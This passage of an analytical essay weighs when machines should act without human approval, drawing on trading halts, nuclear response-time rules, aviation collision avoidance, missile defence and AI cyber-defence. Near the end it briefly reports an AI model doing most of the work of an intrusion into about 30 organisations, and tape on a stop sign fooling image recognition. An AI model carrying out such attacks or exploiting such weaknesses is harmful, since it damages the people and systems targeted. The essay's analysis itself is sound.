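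The exchanges call the bands a first step and will propose a permanent version once they have data. They also told the SEC that starting overnight trading did not depend on approval of the bands, according to the LULD Plan filing.

### Two firms without a working stop

Exchanges halt trading when prices move too far, but a faulty program inside one trading firm can do enormous damage before then, so firms need limits of their own. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had a limit, but it wasn't connected to any system that could enforce it.

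On 1 August 2012 Knight was due to start using new trading software. According to the regulator's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held an old, unused function, and a signal from the new software switched it on. The function kept sending orders even after it had bought or sold enough. In 45 minutes Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million.

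Knight's systems sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. When staff responded to the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too and increased the losses. If they had reacted faster without a correct diagnosis, they would only have made the same mistake sooner.

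The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold without owning them. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic control could have stopped all orders at that point without identifying the fault, and people could then have spent the 45 minutes finding it.

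The single-stock pauses of the time were little help. Prices moved by more than 10% in 37 of the stocks in which Knight did over half the trading. But the rule paused a stock only if its price moved 10% within five minutes, and it didn't apply in the first 15 minutes of trading.

At Citigroup's London trading desk, by contrast, a person approved the order. On 2 May 2022 a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered 58 million in the field for the number of units, which created an order worth $444 billion. According to the British regulators' 2024 notices, a pop-up window listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss them all without scrolling down. Automatic blocks rejected $255 billion of the order, and the other $189 billion went to a program designed to sell it gradually over the day.

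The trader noticed and cancelled the order about a quarter of an hour later. By then the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and several European indices had dropped sharply. The regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total, partly because it had no block that would have rejected the whole order.

The warnings at Citigroup were a form of prior consent, but they gave very little protection because the one that mattered appeared among hundreds of minor ones. The program's slow pace limited the damage more, because it gave a person time to notice the mistake. The program had sold less than 1% of what it was holding when the trader stopped it.

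### Four halts in March 2020

The current market-wide rule first halted trading at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. TD Ameritrade lists halts on four days, all at Level 1 and lasting 15 minutes.

| Date | Start of halt | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the day before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

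The index finished below the 7% threshold on three of the four days, which is weak evidence against the halts. If the market were equally likely to rise or fall after each halt, it would finish lower on at least three days out of four about 31% of the time. The index never fell by 13%, which is consistent with a calming effect, but it might not have fallen that far without the halts.

The halt on 16 March hardly tests the theory, because there was no sequence of panicky trades for it to interrupt. Investors had been reacting to bad news since the previous evening, so the halt began about a second after the market opened.

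A working group of exchanges and financial firms reviewed the four halts and concluded that the rule had worked as intended and calmed the market without doing harm. The exchanges were judging their own rule, but they at least showed that thousands of firms could stop and restart together, with coordination that was lacking in 2010.

### More than a thousand pauses in one morning

On 24 August 2015, American stocks opened sharply lower after Chinese stocks fell. The S&P 500 dropped about 5% in the first few minutes, not enough to trigger a market-wide halt. But the single-stock rule paused trading 1,278 times that day, in 471 stocks and funds, by the SEC staff's count. This was about 30 times the daily average for 2025.

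Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of stocks and trade like a single share. Professional traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying the fund when it is too cheap and selling the stocks it holds. That morning many of the stocks had not yet opened or were paused themselves, so traders couldn't tell what the basket was worth or sell it to protect themselves, and they stopped buying the funds. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about a quarter, several times as much as the index.

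Some funds paused again soon after reopening. Reopening at a very low price put the next bands around that price, so a recovery could hit the upper band and cause another pause. The 471 securities averaged 2.7 pauses each.

The rule applied each security's band correctly, but the pauses interfered with one another. The power grid had the same problem in 2003, when relays that worked to specification pushed power onto other lines. A market-wide halt avoids this interference by stopping trading in a fund and the stocks it holds at the same time. The changes to reopening auctions addressed part of the problem, and a new rule for the reference price at the opening addressed another part.

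### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on the first trading day of 2016. A 5% fall or rise in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

The index reached both thresholds that first afternoon, 4 January. It took more than two hours of trading to fall 5%, but after the halt it fell the remaining 2% in about six minutes. On 7 January it fell 5% in the first 12 minutes and the last 2% in about two minutes after the restart, and the exchanges closed for the day. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and said its harm had outweighed its benefits.

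The speed of the final 2% drop suggests that investors hurried to sell before the market closed. Ordinary bad news could also explain much of that drop, since China's currency was falling and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. Sell orders had also built up during the halt and took effect together when trading resumed. Removing the rule didn't end the decline. The index rose about 2% on 8 January, the first day without the rule, but Chinese shares lost about a fifth of their value over the month.

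China's thresholds were too close together, whatever the cause. After a 7% fall in New York, the index has to drop another 6 percentage points to trigger a second halt, which also lasts only 15 minutes. In China, a further 2-point drop after the first halt would stop all trading until the next day, which gave investors a much stronger reason to sell at once.

### The magnet effect

Economists call this rush towards a threshold the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam gave the standard theoretical account in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). In his model, some large investors have to trade, for reasons such as a need for cash, but can choose when. They normally spread their trades over time to avoid moving the price. If a halt might stop them from trading later, they trade more now, which makes the price more variable and can push it across the threshold.

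A simplified example with invented numbers shows the calculation. A fund has to sell two equal blocks of shares today. If it sells one now and one later, each sale costs it 1% because its own selling lowers the price. If it sells both now, each costs 2%. If a halt prevents the second sale, the fund misses a payment and loses 6% on that block. When the chance of a halt is *p*, the average cost of waiting is:

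½ × 1% + ½ × [(1 − *p*) × 1% + *p* × 6%] = 1% + 2.5% × *p*

The fund is better off selling everything at once when this is more than 2%, which happens when *p* is above 40%. Suppose the market is 1.5% above the threshold. A patient fund would push it down by 1% without causing a halt, but a worried fund would push it down by 2% and cause one. If other funds make the same calculation, *p* rises for all of them, and their selling can cause the halt they feared.

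The outcome depends on how much investors lose by waiting. If a halt lasts only 15 minutes and the fund has until the evening to raise its cash, the 6% loss might shrink to almost nothing, and investors would never gain by selling early.

*An experimental study of circuit breakers* (2001), by Lucy Ackert, Bryan Church and Narayanan Jayaraman, tested the idea in nine small laboratory markets, where people traded an asset whose true value the researchers controlled. Some markets could close early after a large price change, some could only pause, and some had no interruptions. People traded earlier when they faced a possible closure, as the theory predicts, but the rule made no measurable difference to how far prices strayed from the true value. With only nine markets and small sums at stake, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

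Evidence from a real market points more clearly to an effect on prices. For *The magnet effect of price limits* (2009), Ping-Hung Hsieh, Yong Kim and Jimmy Yang studied individual trades in 2000 on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where no stock could rise or fall by more than 7% in a day. They estimated that the chance of a further rise increased noticeably when a price was within about nine ticks (the smallest steps in which a price can change) of its upper limit. The chance of a further fall increased noticeably within about four ticks of the lower limit. Panic alone is unlikely to explain why the effect began further from the limit when prices were rising.

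Taiwan's rule only stopped trades beyond the limit, so a stock could still trade at the limit. The results from Taiwan may not apply to a rule that stops all trading for a few minutes. Taiwan's rule is most similar to the American price bands, where a stock at the edge of its band can also keep trading for up to 15 seconds.

In *How effective are trading pauses?* (2019), Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath used Nasdaq order records to compare American stocks under the new pause rules with similar stocks outside them. They found that traders behaved differently as soon as a pause was possible. The pauses tended to interrupt a run of falling or rising prices and helped the market find a new price, but afterwards prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider.

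### What a fair test would need

Defenders of halts have a good answer to some of these criticisms. A stock can fall faster near a threshold because the news is getting worse, in which case its fall would have sped up even without the threshold. The clearest failures also come from rules with obvious faults, such as the narrow gap between China's thresholds, and exchanges can correct these without giving up halts. Besides calming traders, halts are meant to prevent trades at ridiculous prices. Thousands of small investors sold at such prices in 2010 through no fault of their own, and a price band prevents most of these trades even if traders are just as nervous five minutes later.

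The last point is the strongest, because a band that forbids a trade at one cent does so every time, while whether a halt calms people depends on psychology and timing. But the band also means that a stock whose value really has collapsed takes longer to reach its new price, and someone who urgently needs to sell has to wait.

It is hard to tell whether halts calm markets because they happen on the worst days. Comparing those days with ordinary ones makes halts look harmful because the news was bad. Looking only at what happened next can make halts look helpful, because extreme falls are often followed by a partial recovery with or without a halt. The recovery after the five-second halt in Chicago could be an example. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve was also taking emergency measures, including an interest-rate cut the evening before the third halt, and nobody can separate their effect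 from that of the halts.

Researchers can better estimate the effect of a pause by comparing stocks that just reached a threshold with stocks that just missed it. The two groups would have had similar news, so any later difference between them would probably come from the pause. This comparison wouldn't measure the magnet effect, because investors in both groups knew about the rule and may have hurried to sell before a halt. To measure that effect, an exchange would have to give similar stocks different thresholds, or none, preferably at random.

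Overnight trading will allow only a rough comparison. The same stocks will have automatic pauses by day and none at night, but far fewer people trade at night and the bands are up to four times as wide. The exchanges have promised to report what they learn before they propose permanent rules, and they could learn more by testing two band widths at the same time.

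## How can one tell which decisions should not wait?

Most designers have to decide who approves an action before the system has had a chance to fail, so they can't experiment as an exchange can. They can still compare the losses each arrangement would probably cause. A decision shouldn't wait for approval if doing nothing would cause greater losses, on average, than acting on every alarm.

### The expected loss from one alarm

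Suppose a machine raises an alarm and proposes an action. The comparison needs six numbers:

- *p* is the chance that the danger is real.
- *M* is the loss from a missed action.
- *F* is the loss from a false action.
- *q* is the chance that the operator's answer comes too late.
- *m* is the chance that an operator who answers in time refuses a needed action.
- *w* is the chance that an operator who answers in time approves a wrong one.

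A machine with preset authority acts on every alarm, so it loses something only when the alarm is false:

automatic action = (1 − *p*)*F*

Under prior consent, the system misses a real danger if the answer is late or the operator wrongly refuses. It takes a false action only if the operator approves it in time:

prior consent = *pM*[*q* + (1 − *q*)*m*] + (1 − *p*)*F*(1 − *q*)*w*

Under a veto window, a late answer lets the machine go ahead:

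veto window = (1 − *p*)*F*[*q* + (1 − *q*)*w*] + *pM*(1 − *q*)*m*

It helps to add a fourth option, never acting at all, which costs *pM*.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used an earlier form of this calculation to decide whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. They compared expected values based on each one's rate of misses and false alarms, the consequences of mistakes and the prior chance of a failure. The formulas above apply the same idea to a person and a machine that share one decision.

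The table works through two alarms with invented numbers.

| | Alarm A | Alarm B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance the danger is real (*p*) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Loss from a missed action (*M*) | 1,000 | 10 |
| Loss from a false action (*F*) | 1 | 30 |
| Chance of a late answer (*q*) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a wrong refusal (*m*) | no effect | 0.05 |
| Chance of a wrong approval (*w*) | no effect | 0.3 |
| **Expected loss: automatic action** | **0.1** | **15** |
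| **Expected loss: prior consent** | **900** | **4.8** |
| **Expected loss: veto window** | **0.1** | **5.8** |
| **Expected loss: never acting** | **900** | **5** |

With Alarm A, as with a short circuit beside a power station, people can never answer in time. Requiring their consent first therefore amounts to never acting, and giving them time to veto amounts to acting automatically.

Alarm B is more like a contact that could be either a missile or a friendly aircraft. Prior consent does best, but only slightly better than never firing, which would mean a loss of 5. If friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered missiles, as they did over Iraq in 2003, *p* could be much lower. At *p* = 0.1, prior consent would mean a loss of 7.4 and never firing a loss of only 1, so the crew should hold fire unless it can get better information.

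### Choosing the default first

Subtracting one formula from another shows what the choice depends on. The difference between prior consent and a veto window is:

prior consent − veto window = *q*[*pM* − (1 − *p*)*F*]

The choice between the two arrangements doesn't depend on the operator's skill (*m* and *w*), because they differ only when no answer comes in time. The better arrangement is therefore the one with the better default. Acting is the better default when *p* is above *F* / (*F* + *M*). For alarm A that threshold is about 0.1%, so engineers don't need a precise estimate of *p*. For alarm B it is 75%.

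The operator's skill matters in the comparison between a veto window and automatic action:

automatic action − veto window = (1 − *q*)[(1 − *p*)*F*(1 − *w*) − *pMm*]

The first term in the square brackets is the loss the operator prevents by stopping false actions, and the second is the loss the operator causes by stopping needed ones. A veto is worth having if the first is larger. Delay by the operator reduces the benefit but can't turn it into a loss.

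Prior consent is therefore the best of the three options only where never acting would be better than always acting. In other cases, requiring a skilled operator's prior consent can still be better than automatic action, but giving the same operator a veto window would be better than either.

An operator who approves everything has *m* = 0 and *w* = 1. The loss from prior consent then becomes:

*q* × *pM* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*)*F*

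The loss from requiring this operator's consent is an average of the losses from never acting and from acting automatically, weighted by how often the answer is late. It can be lower than the loss from acting automatically only if the loss from never acting is lower still. For alarm B, the loss is 15 from acting automatically, 14 from requiring consent and 5 from never acting. The entire reduction from 15 to 14 comes from approvals that arrive too late to have any effect.

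### What the formulas assume

The formulas treat the operator's errors as independent of the machine's, but they often aren't when both use the same data. Suppose tests on ordinary examples put *w* at 0.3, but operators approve 80% of the machine's actual false alarms. Prior consent for alarm B then gives a loss of 11.5, more than twice the loss from never acting. Designers should therefore measure *w* on cases where the machine has already raised a false alarm.

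They also need to know the probabilities, which affect one another. An operator who takes longer to check will approve fewer wrong actions but answer late more often. Rare dangers provide too few cases to estimate *p* well, but a rough estimate is enough if it is clearly on one side of the threshold.

The last assumption, that an action works as well at the deadline as at the start, favours the veto window. It makes the loss for alarm A appear no greater with a veto window than with automatic action. If waiting for the window to close allowed just 1% of the damage to occur, it would add 0.9 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 9 to a loss of 0.1. A veto window that nobody can use in time may therefore be much worse than automatic action.

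### Half an hour in a nuclear control room

Nuclear regulators use a simpler test based on how soon the plant needs a response. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, says safety systems should start automatically for any fault that needs action within about 30 minutes. Operators may act sooner, but the main safety analysis can't rely on that, so in effect it sets *q* at 1 for the first half-hour.

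ONR explains that operators are most likely to make mistakes immediately after an accident begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms they don't yet understand. The rule requires designers to provide systems that can run unaided until this period has passed. The figure doesn't come from a study of how long operators need. They can respond to a simple alarm in well under two minutes, but diagnosing a reactor fault can be much harder.

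Suppose, for example, that the control room gets the signal at minute 0, operators are ready to act at minute 12, and the task takes 8 minutes. They would probably finish at minute 20, but the analysis must use a start time no earlier than minute 30, which puts the finish at minute 38. If cooling has to begin by minute 35, the design fails, and the owner has to automate the task or give the operators more time. The half-hour is a minimum, so if the operators needed 40 minutes to diagnose the fault, the start time in the analysis would have to be minute 40.

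Regulators differ on when to start counting the time. ONR counts from when control room staff learn that the plant needs protection, whereas WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators, counts from when the fault begins. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

Operators have more power to start a safety system than to stop one. They may start it early or step in if it fails, but the design should prevent them from switching it off while it is working correctly and the plant still needs it. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically, because a misleading reading made them think the reactor had too much water. An unnecessary start usually means some lost production, so it makes sense to restrict stopping a safety system more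 than starting one.

ONR allows exceptions where the diagnosis is easy. It may accept that a crane driver can respond in less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already paying attention, can recognise the few possible faults and always responds by stopping the crane. Owners of older plants can also argue for earlier action by operators if automation isn't reasonably practicable, but they have to show that the alarms are clear, the task is simple and the staff practise it. Studies that estimate the overall probability of an accident use realistic response times instead of the 30-minute rule.

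American practice relies more on calculating the time for each task. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) sets out how to calculate, validate and track the time limits for manual actions. Guidance from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, is meant to ensure that each action operators take during a fire is feasible and reliable.

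A fixed half-hour minimum is crude because it treats easy and difficult diagnoses alike unless the owner argues for an exception. But owners can save money by assuming that their operators are fast and accurate, and a fixed minimum leaves less room for optimistic estimates of *q*, *m* and *w*.

### Authority that changes during a take-off

During a take-off, the right response to an engine failure can change within seconds. Before each take-off, the pilots work out a decision speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. If an engine fails below V1, they should stop. Above V1, they may not have enough runway left to stop, so they should take off and then make an emergency landing.

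Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, writes that pilots have only 1 or 2 seconds to notice the alert, analyse the situation, decide and begin to stop. As an illustration, an aircraft moving at 75 metres a second and accelerating by 2 metres a second every second would travel about 150 metres in 2 seconds and gain about 8 knots. If the alert came 5 knots below V1, the correct response would change from stopping to continuing while the pilot was still deciding.

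Inagaki built a probability model of this decision. The sensor can raise a false alert, and the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, since a burst tyre or a bird strike may feel like an engine failure. Wrong and late decisions have costs that depend on the circumstances. He compared the expected losses once an alert had sounded and concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority:

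- **Far below V1**, the pilot should decide.
- **Almost at V1**, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.
- **In between**, the answer depends on the situation.

These results fit the expected-loss formulas. Far below V1, the pilot has time to reject a false alert, so *q* is low. Close to V1, *q* rises sharply, and a late attempt to stop can be worse than either stopping or continuing promptly. But the conclusion depends on how often pilots hesitate, which is hard to measure because the event is so rare.

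A pilot who sees the message "Engine failure" has to interpret it, because it means stop before V1 and continue after it. Inagaki's analysis found that pilots could keep authority throughout only if the display gave the instruction directly, as "Go" or "Abort". When he and two colleagues tested the idea, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than with transfers of authority between pilot and computer.

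Aircraft designers also delay some distracting alarms at this point. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft reaches, for example, 400 feet, or until a set time after V1, such as 25 seconds. The crew can no longer stop safely, so an immediate alarm would add to their work without giving them a better option.

Leaving the operator to switch on the automation has its own risks. Inagaki cites laboratory studies in which tired people were less likely to turn it on when they should have, and automatic switching seemed to work better when the workload rose suddenly. Combat aircraft with automatic ground-collision avoidance don't need the pilot to switch it on. The computer warns the pilot to pull up, and takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond. This gives the pilot a veto window, in which pulling up prevents the automatic pull-up.

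The best arrangement can also depend on what the designer wants to minimise. Inagaki describes a simulation that compared prior consent, a veto window and automatic action for handling a leaking steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant. The veto window gave the shortest expected completion time, while automatic action put the least mental load on the operator. The simulation varied the reliability of both the operator and the automation, which may explain why automatic action wasn't the fastest.

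### Two instructions over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if a collision is close, tells them to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

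According to Sheridan and Nadler's *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (2006), the air traffic controller next told the Tupolev to descend. TCAS then directed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller didn't know about the TCAS instructions, because the system sent them only to the pilots. He was working alone at two radar screens, and the main radar system was down for maintenance. Controllers in Germany saw the danger and tried to phone him, but couldn't get through.

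According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the German investigators found the international rules ambiguous about whether pilots should obey TCAS or the controller, and national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted them differently. DW, a German broadcaster, reported that an International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) document already told pilots to follow TCAS if the two conflicted. Russian officials said their crews were expected to consider both before deciding.

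The danger was also known before the Überlingen collision. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other after a similar conflict between a controller and TCAS, and about 100 people were hurt. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, was preparing its *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) when the collision happened. The bulletin urged all crews to follow TCAS and included a case in which a controller's instruction contradicted the system.

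FlightGlobal reports that the investigators asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller said, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. ICAO now instructs pilots to follow TCAS even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The pilot still flies the manoeuvre, but the people who write the rules now choose between TCAS and the controller.

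The main argument for this rule is coordination. Suppose each crew independently follows TCAS nine times out of ten and otherwise does the opposite. Both aircraft would then go the same way in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of encounters. The expected-loss formulas omit this risk because they cover one operator at a time. A pilot who overrides the system for a good reason can still cause a collision, because the other crew is relying on both aircraft to follow TCAS.

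The rule could be wrong in a particular case, since TCAS sometimes gives unnecessary instructions. Inagaki (2003) thought pilots could ignore an instruction if they were certain it was wrong. But pilots should begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, which leaves little time to become certain. The investigators also recommended sending TCAS instructions to the controller automatically. This would take none of the pilots' time, and the controller would know not to contradict the system.

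### Responsibility and deception

The formulas don't determine who should answer for a mistake. For alarm A, a veto window and automatic action have the same expected loss, but the veto makes an operator appear responsible for something they had no time to prevent. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace* quotes Pritchett's complaint that automation acts freely while people remain responsible for the result. She also argues that most autonomous systems can't detect their limits and request help.

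It would be fairer to hold people responsible for decisions they had time to make. With preset authority, those decisions include the settings, the tests and the choice to switch the system on. A Swiss court took a similar approach to the Überlingen collision. A bereaved father had already murdered the controller, and the court convicted four managers at the air traffic company over the collision.

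Some people would also object to comparing deaths with lost production on a single scale. They can still use the method to work out how much weight each loss would need for one arrangement to be better than another.

Adversaries are a more practical problem because they can change *p*. An enemy who learns what triggers an automatic action can imitate it. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile as long as:

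number of false alarms < number of real alarms × *M* / *F*

With nine real alarms, an enemy would have to cause about 9,000 false ones to make automatic action a bad policy under alarm A's losses, but only three under alarm B's. Automatic action is therefore easiest to exploit where a false action does much more harm than a missed one.

Requiring approval doesn't solve this problem, because an enemy can also send many decoys to overload the operator and raise *q*. A system that needs prior consent will then miss more real attacks, and one with a veto window will act on more decoys. Designers can limit the damage by capping how many times the machine may act before a person has to renew its authority. The cap would have to be high enough for a real mass attack, or the enemy could use decoys to exhaust it.

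### Making more time

Designers can often lengthen the time budget, which the formulas treat as fixed. ONR gives the example of a supply of cooling water large enough that nobody has to act early in an accident. If a plant uses 4 cubic metres a minute, a 60-cubic-metre tank lasts 15 minutes and a 120-cubic-metre tank lasts 30. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, an earlier American standard also covered design changes that make automatic action unnecessary.

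The formulas can help estimate what the extra time is worth. Suppose an alarm has *p* = 0.5, *M* = 100, *F* = 30, *m* = 0.05 and *w* = 0.3. Acting is the better default, and with a veto window the average cost per alarm is 11 if half the answers are late. If a larger tank cut late answers to one in ten, the cost would fall to 7.8. Over ten such alarms the tank would save 32, which the owner could compare with its price. The saving might be greater, since operators with more time should also make fewer mistakes.

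Where designers can't slow the danger, they may be able to let the person start preparing earlier. TCAS alerts pilots to nearby traffic before it tells them to climb or descend, so they can get ready to respond. The machine can also take a minor, reversible step while a person considers a more serious one, as when an exchange pauses trading before deciding whether to cancel trades.

Earlier detection might have prevented the Überlingen collision. A ground-based warning system could have alerted the controller about two minutes beforehand, but technicians had switched it off for maintenance and he didn't know. That warning would probably have given him enough time to separate the aircraft before TCAS instructed either crew.

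## Does the case for acting without approval carry over to AI systems?

The case carries over to some uses of AI. A large missile salvo or an attack on a computer network, like a short circuit, can leave too little time for a person to approve each response. But a relay applies a rule that engineers can write down and test, while many AI systems learn their rules from examples and may fail in ways nobody has tested for. The case is strongest for simple mechanisms that stop something, such as a switch that shuts down an AI system when it goes wrong.

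### Golden Dome

The United States is developing Golden Dome, a missile defence that would include interceptors in orbit. Its programme manager, General Michael Guetlein, told a conference on 14 September 2026 that its command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, quote him and agree that no chain of command could act on thousands of tracks in the time a hypersonic attack allows. They work in the defence industry and support the programme.

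Rough arithmetic supports them. An interceptor in orbit can hit a missile on its way up only while the missile's engine is burning. If the engine burns for 180 seconds, satellites need 40 to detect and track the launch, and the interceptor needs 90 to arrive, an operator has 50 seconds to decide. That may be enough for one launch, but approving shots at 200 missiles, at 3 seconds each, would take ten minutes. These figures are invented, but no plausible ones would make shot-by-shot approval work in a mass attack. With these figures, a prepared commander would still have time to make one decision about the attack as a whole.

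Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens if an adversary learns what triggers the change. In a surprise attack, the time needed to switch out of the peacetime setting would also count towards approval latency. In a long crisis, the system might stay in automatic mode for weeks while nearly everything it tracked was harmless, as Patriot batteries did over Iraq.

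Two of the episodes cited as warnings had little to do with speed. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights, and nobody had the authority to act. Commanders had more than two weeks to settle the rules they needed. In January 2024, an attack drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. It arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and the base fired no interceptor. This was the opposite error to the Patriot shootdowns, but better identification would have helped in both cases.

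Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend Israel's Home Front Command as a model. Its radars can trigger a public warning within seconds, without human approval, because people wrote the rules beforehand and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. Golden Dome won't have that much experience. Its mistakes could also be far more serious, since an interceptor launched by mistake could destroy another country's space rocket, while a false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes.

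AI can also give people more time to decide. Military Times reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants software that combines radar, satellite and other data and displays the result within five seconds, preferably two. If analysts take longer to do the same work, the software would leave more time for the person deciding. But the unit also wants the alerts to be able to drive automated systems, so the Pentagon could instead use the software to act without a human decision.

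### Cyber-defence at machine speed

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, argues that requiring a person to approve each response limits a defence to human speed, while an attacker may not accept that limit. The piece relies on the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker that measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it.

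| Average time to first attack | When the average fell to this level |
| --- | --- |
| One year | About 2021 |
| One month | 2025 |
| One week | 2026 |
| One day | 2026 |
| One hour | Later in 2026 (projected) |
| One minute | By 2028 (projected) |

The last two rows are forecasts. The others give the average time to first attack, which leaves out flaws that nobody exploits. The average also measures the time until the first attack anywhere. A particular company will often have longer, though automated attacks could narrow the difference.

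Approval may not be the slowest step. Suppose a company needs 4 hours to test a software patch and 6 hours to install it. If the patch is due within a day, the company can spend up to 14 hours on approval, but if it is due within an hour, it will be 9 hours late even if nobody reviews it.

The number of flaws is a better argument for automation. Anthropic says its AI model Claude found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software, according to the Cipher Brief piece. If each correction took half an hour to check, one reviewer would need more than 250 hours, or over six working weeks, to check them all.

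A commentary published by the Modern War Institute at West Point describes an intrusion, disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI model did most of the work of attacking about 30 organisations, while people made decisions at a handful of points. The attackers gained speed without giving up every human decision, and defenders could do the same.

A defender can reasonably let a machine disconnect an infected office computer without approval, because this usually puts the computer in a safe state and staff can reconnect it later. A hospital would have to exempt equipment that patients depend on. Patches deserve more checking, because a bad one can break the same program on thousands of computers. Automatic retaliation is hardest to justify, because the computers used in an attack may belong to another victim.

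The Cipher Brief piece argues that human reviewers lose much of the time the machine saved if they repeat its work, and serve little purpose if they don't. But a reviewer can check one fact the machine lacks, such as whether surgeons are using a server, without repeating the rest of the analysis. The piece says reviewers still catch some errors, though these are becoming rarer.

### What changes when a machine learns its rule

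A relay compares a few measurements with preset limits. If engineers test three measurements at 100 values each, they can try all million combinations in 12 days at one per second. Real relays also respond to changes over time, so a full test takes longer. Engineers can't test an image-recognition system this way, because even a small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

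Testers have to estimate a learned system's error rate from samples. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* random tests, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. In 2003 Patriot would have needed an error rate of about 1 in 450,000 flights to keep friendly aircraft to 1% of its targets. To show that a learned system was that reliable, testers would need about 1.35 million trials without a mistake.

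Even then, the result would apply only to conditions like those in the tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gives an example in a paper urging Congress to regulate autonomous weapons. Developers had trained the image recognition in Maven, a Pentagon intelligence system, on data from Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the image recognition was of little use for monitoring refugees until they added satellite images from Ukraine. ARI warns that a targeting system used in the wrong place can give confident but incorrect answers, with no sign to the operator that anything has changed.

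Systems with fixed rules also fail in conditions their designers didn't expect, as Patriot and the zone 3 relays in Ohio did. But investigators could identify the faulty criterion in each case, and engineers could rewrite it. Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies ethics, told a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that statistical AI can give very different outputs after small changes to its inputs, and that it can be hard to reconstruct why afterwards (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Developers can retrain a system on the cases it got wrong, but this may change its other answers, so they have to repeat the earlier tests.

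An enemy can search for inputs that cause an AI system to make mistakes. ARI cites research in which a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made an image-recognition system read it as a speed limit sign. An enemy can also imitate the trigger for a fixed rule, but engineers can at least work out what would set the rule off.

Copies of one AI model also tend to share its errors. Suppose 1,000 copies each make one decision a day and misjudge 1% of situations. If they all face different situations, about ten will go wrong on a typical day, and staff can learn from the mistakes. If they all face the same situation, nothing will go wrong on 99 days out of 100, but on the other day all 1,000 will fail. The average number of errors is the same, but in the second case staff get less warning and have no working copy as a backup.

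Software can also be extended to new tasks more easily than a relay, which won't protect another power line unless engineers install and set it there. ARI points out that newer systems can look for hidden vehicles and people as well as missiles and jets in open sky. A good record against missiles is little evidence that a system can tell a soldier from a farmer. ARI wants suppliers to document each system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses before the Pentagon awards a contract. This would help only if commanders followed the documentation.

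### Deadlines that armies set for themselves

The Washington hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, also dealt with AI that recommends targets for people to approve. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said AI had shortened decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and questioned whether someone supervising several systems could catch a bad recommendation in time.

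A few minutes is a long time in air defence, but it may be too short to check whether a building is still in military use. The reason for the deadline also matters. An incoming rocket's flight time limits how long defenders have to respond, whereas a commander usually chooses when to attack a building.

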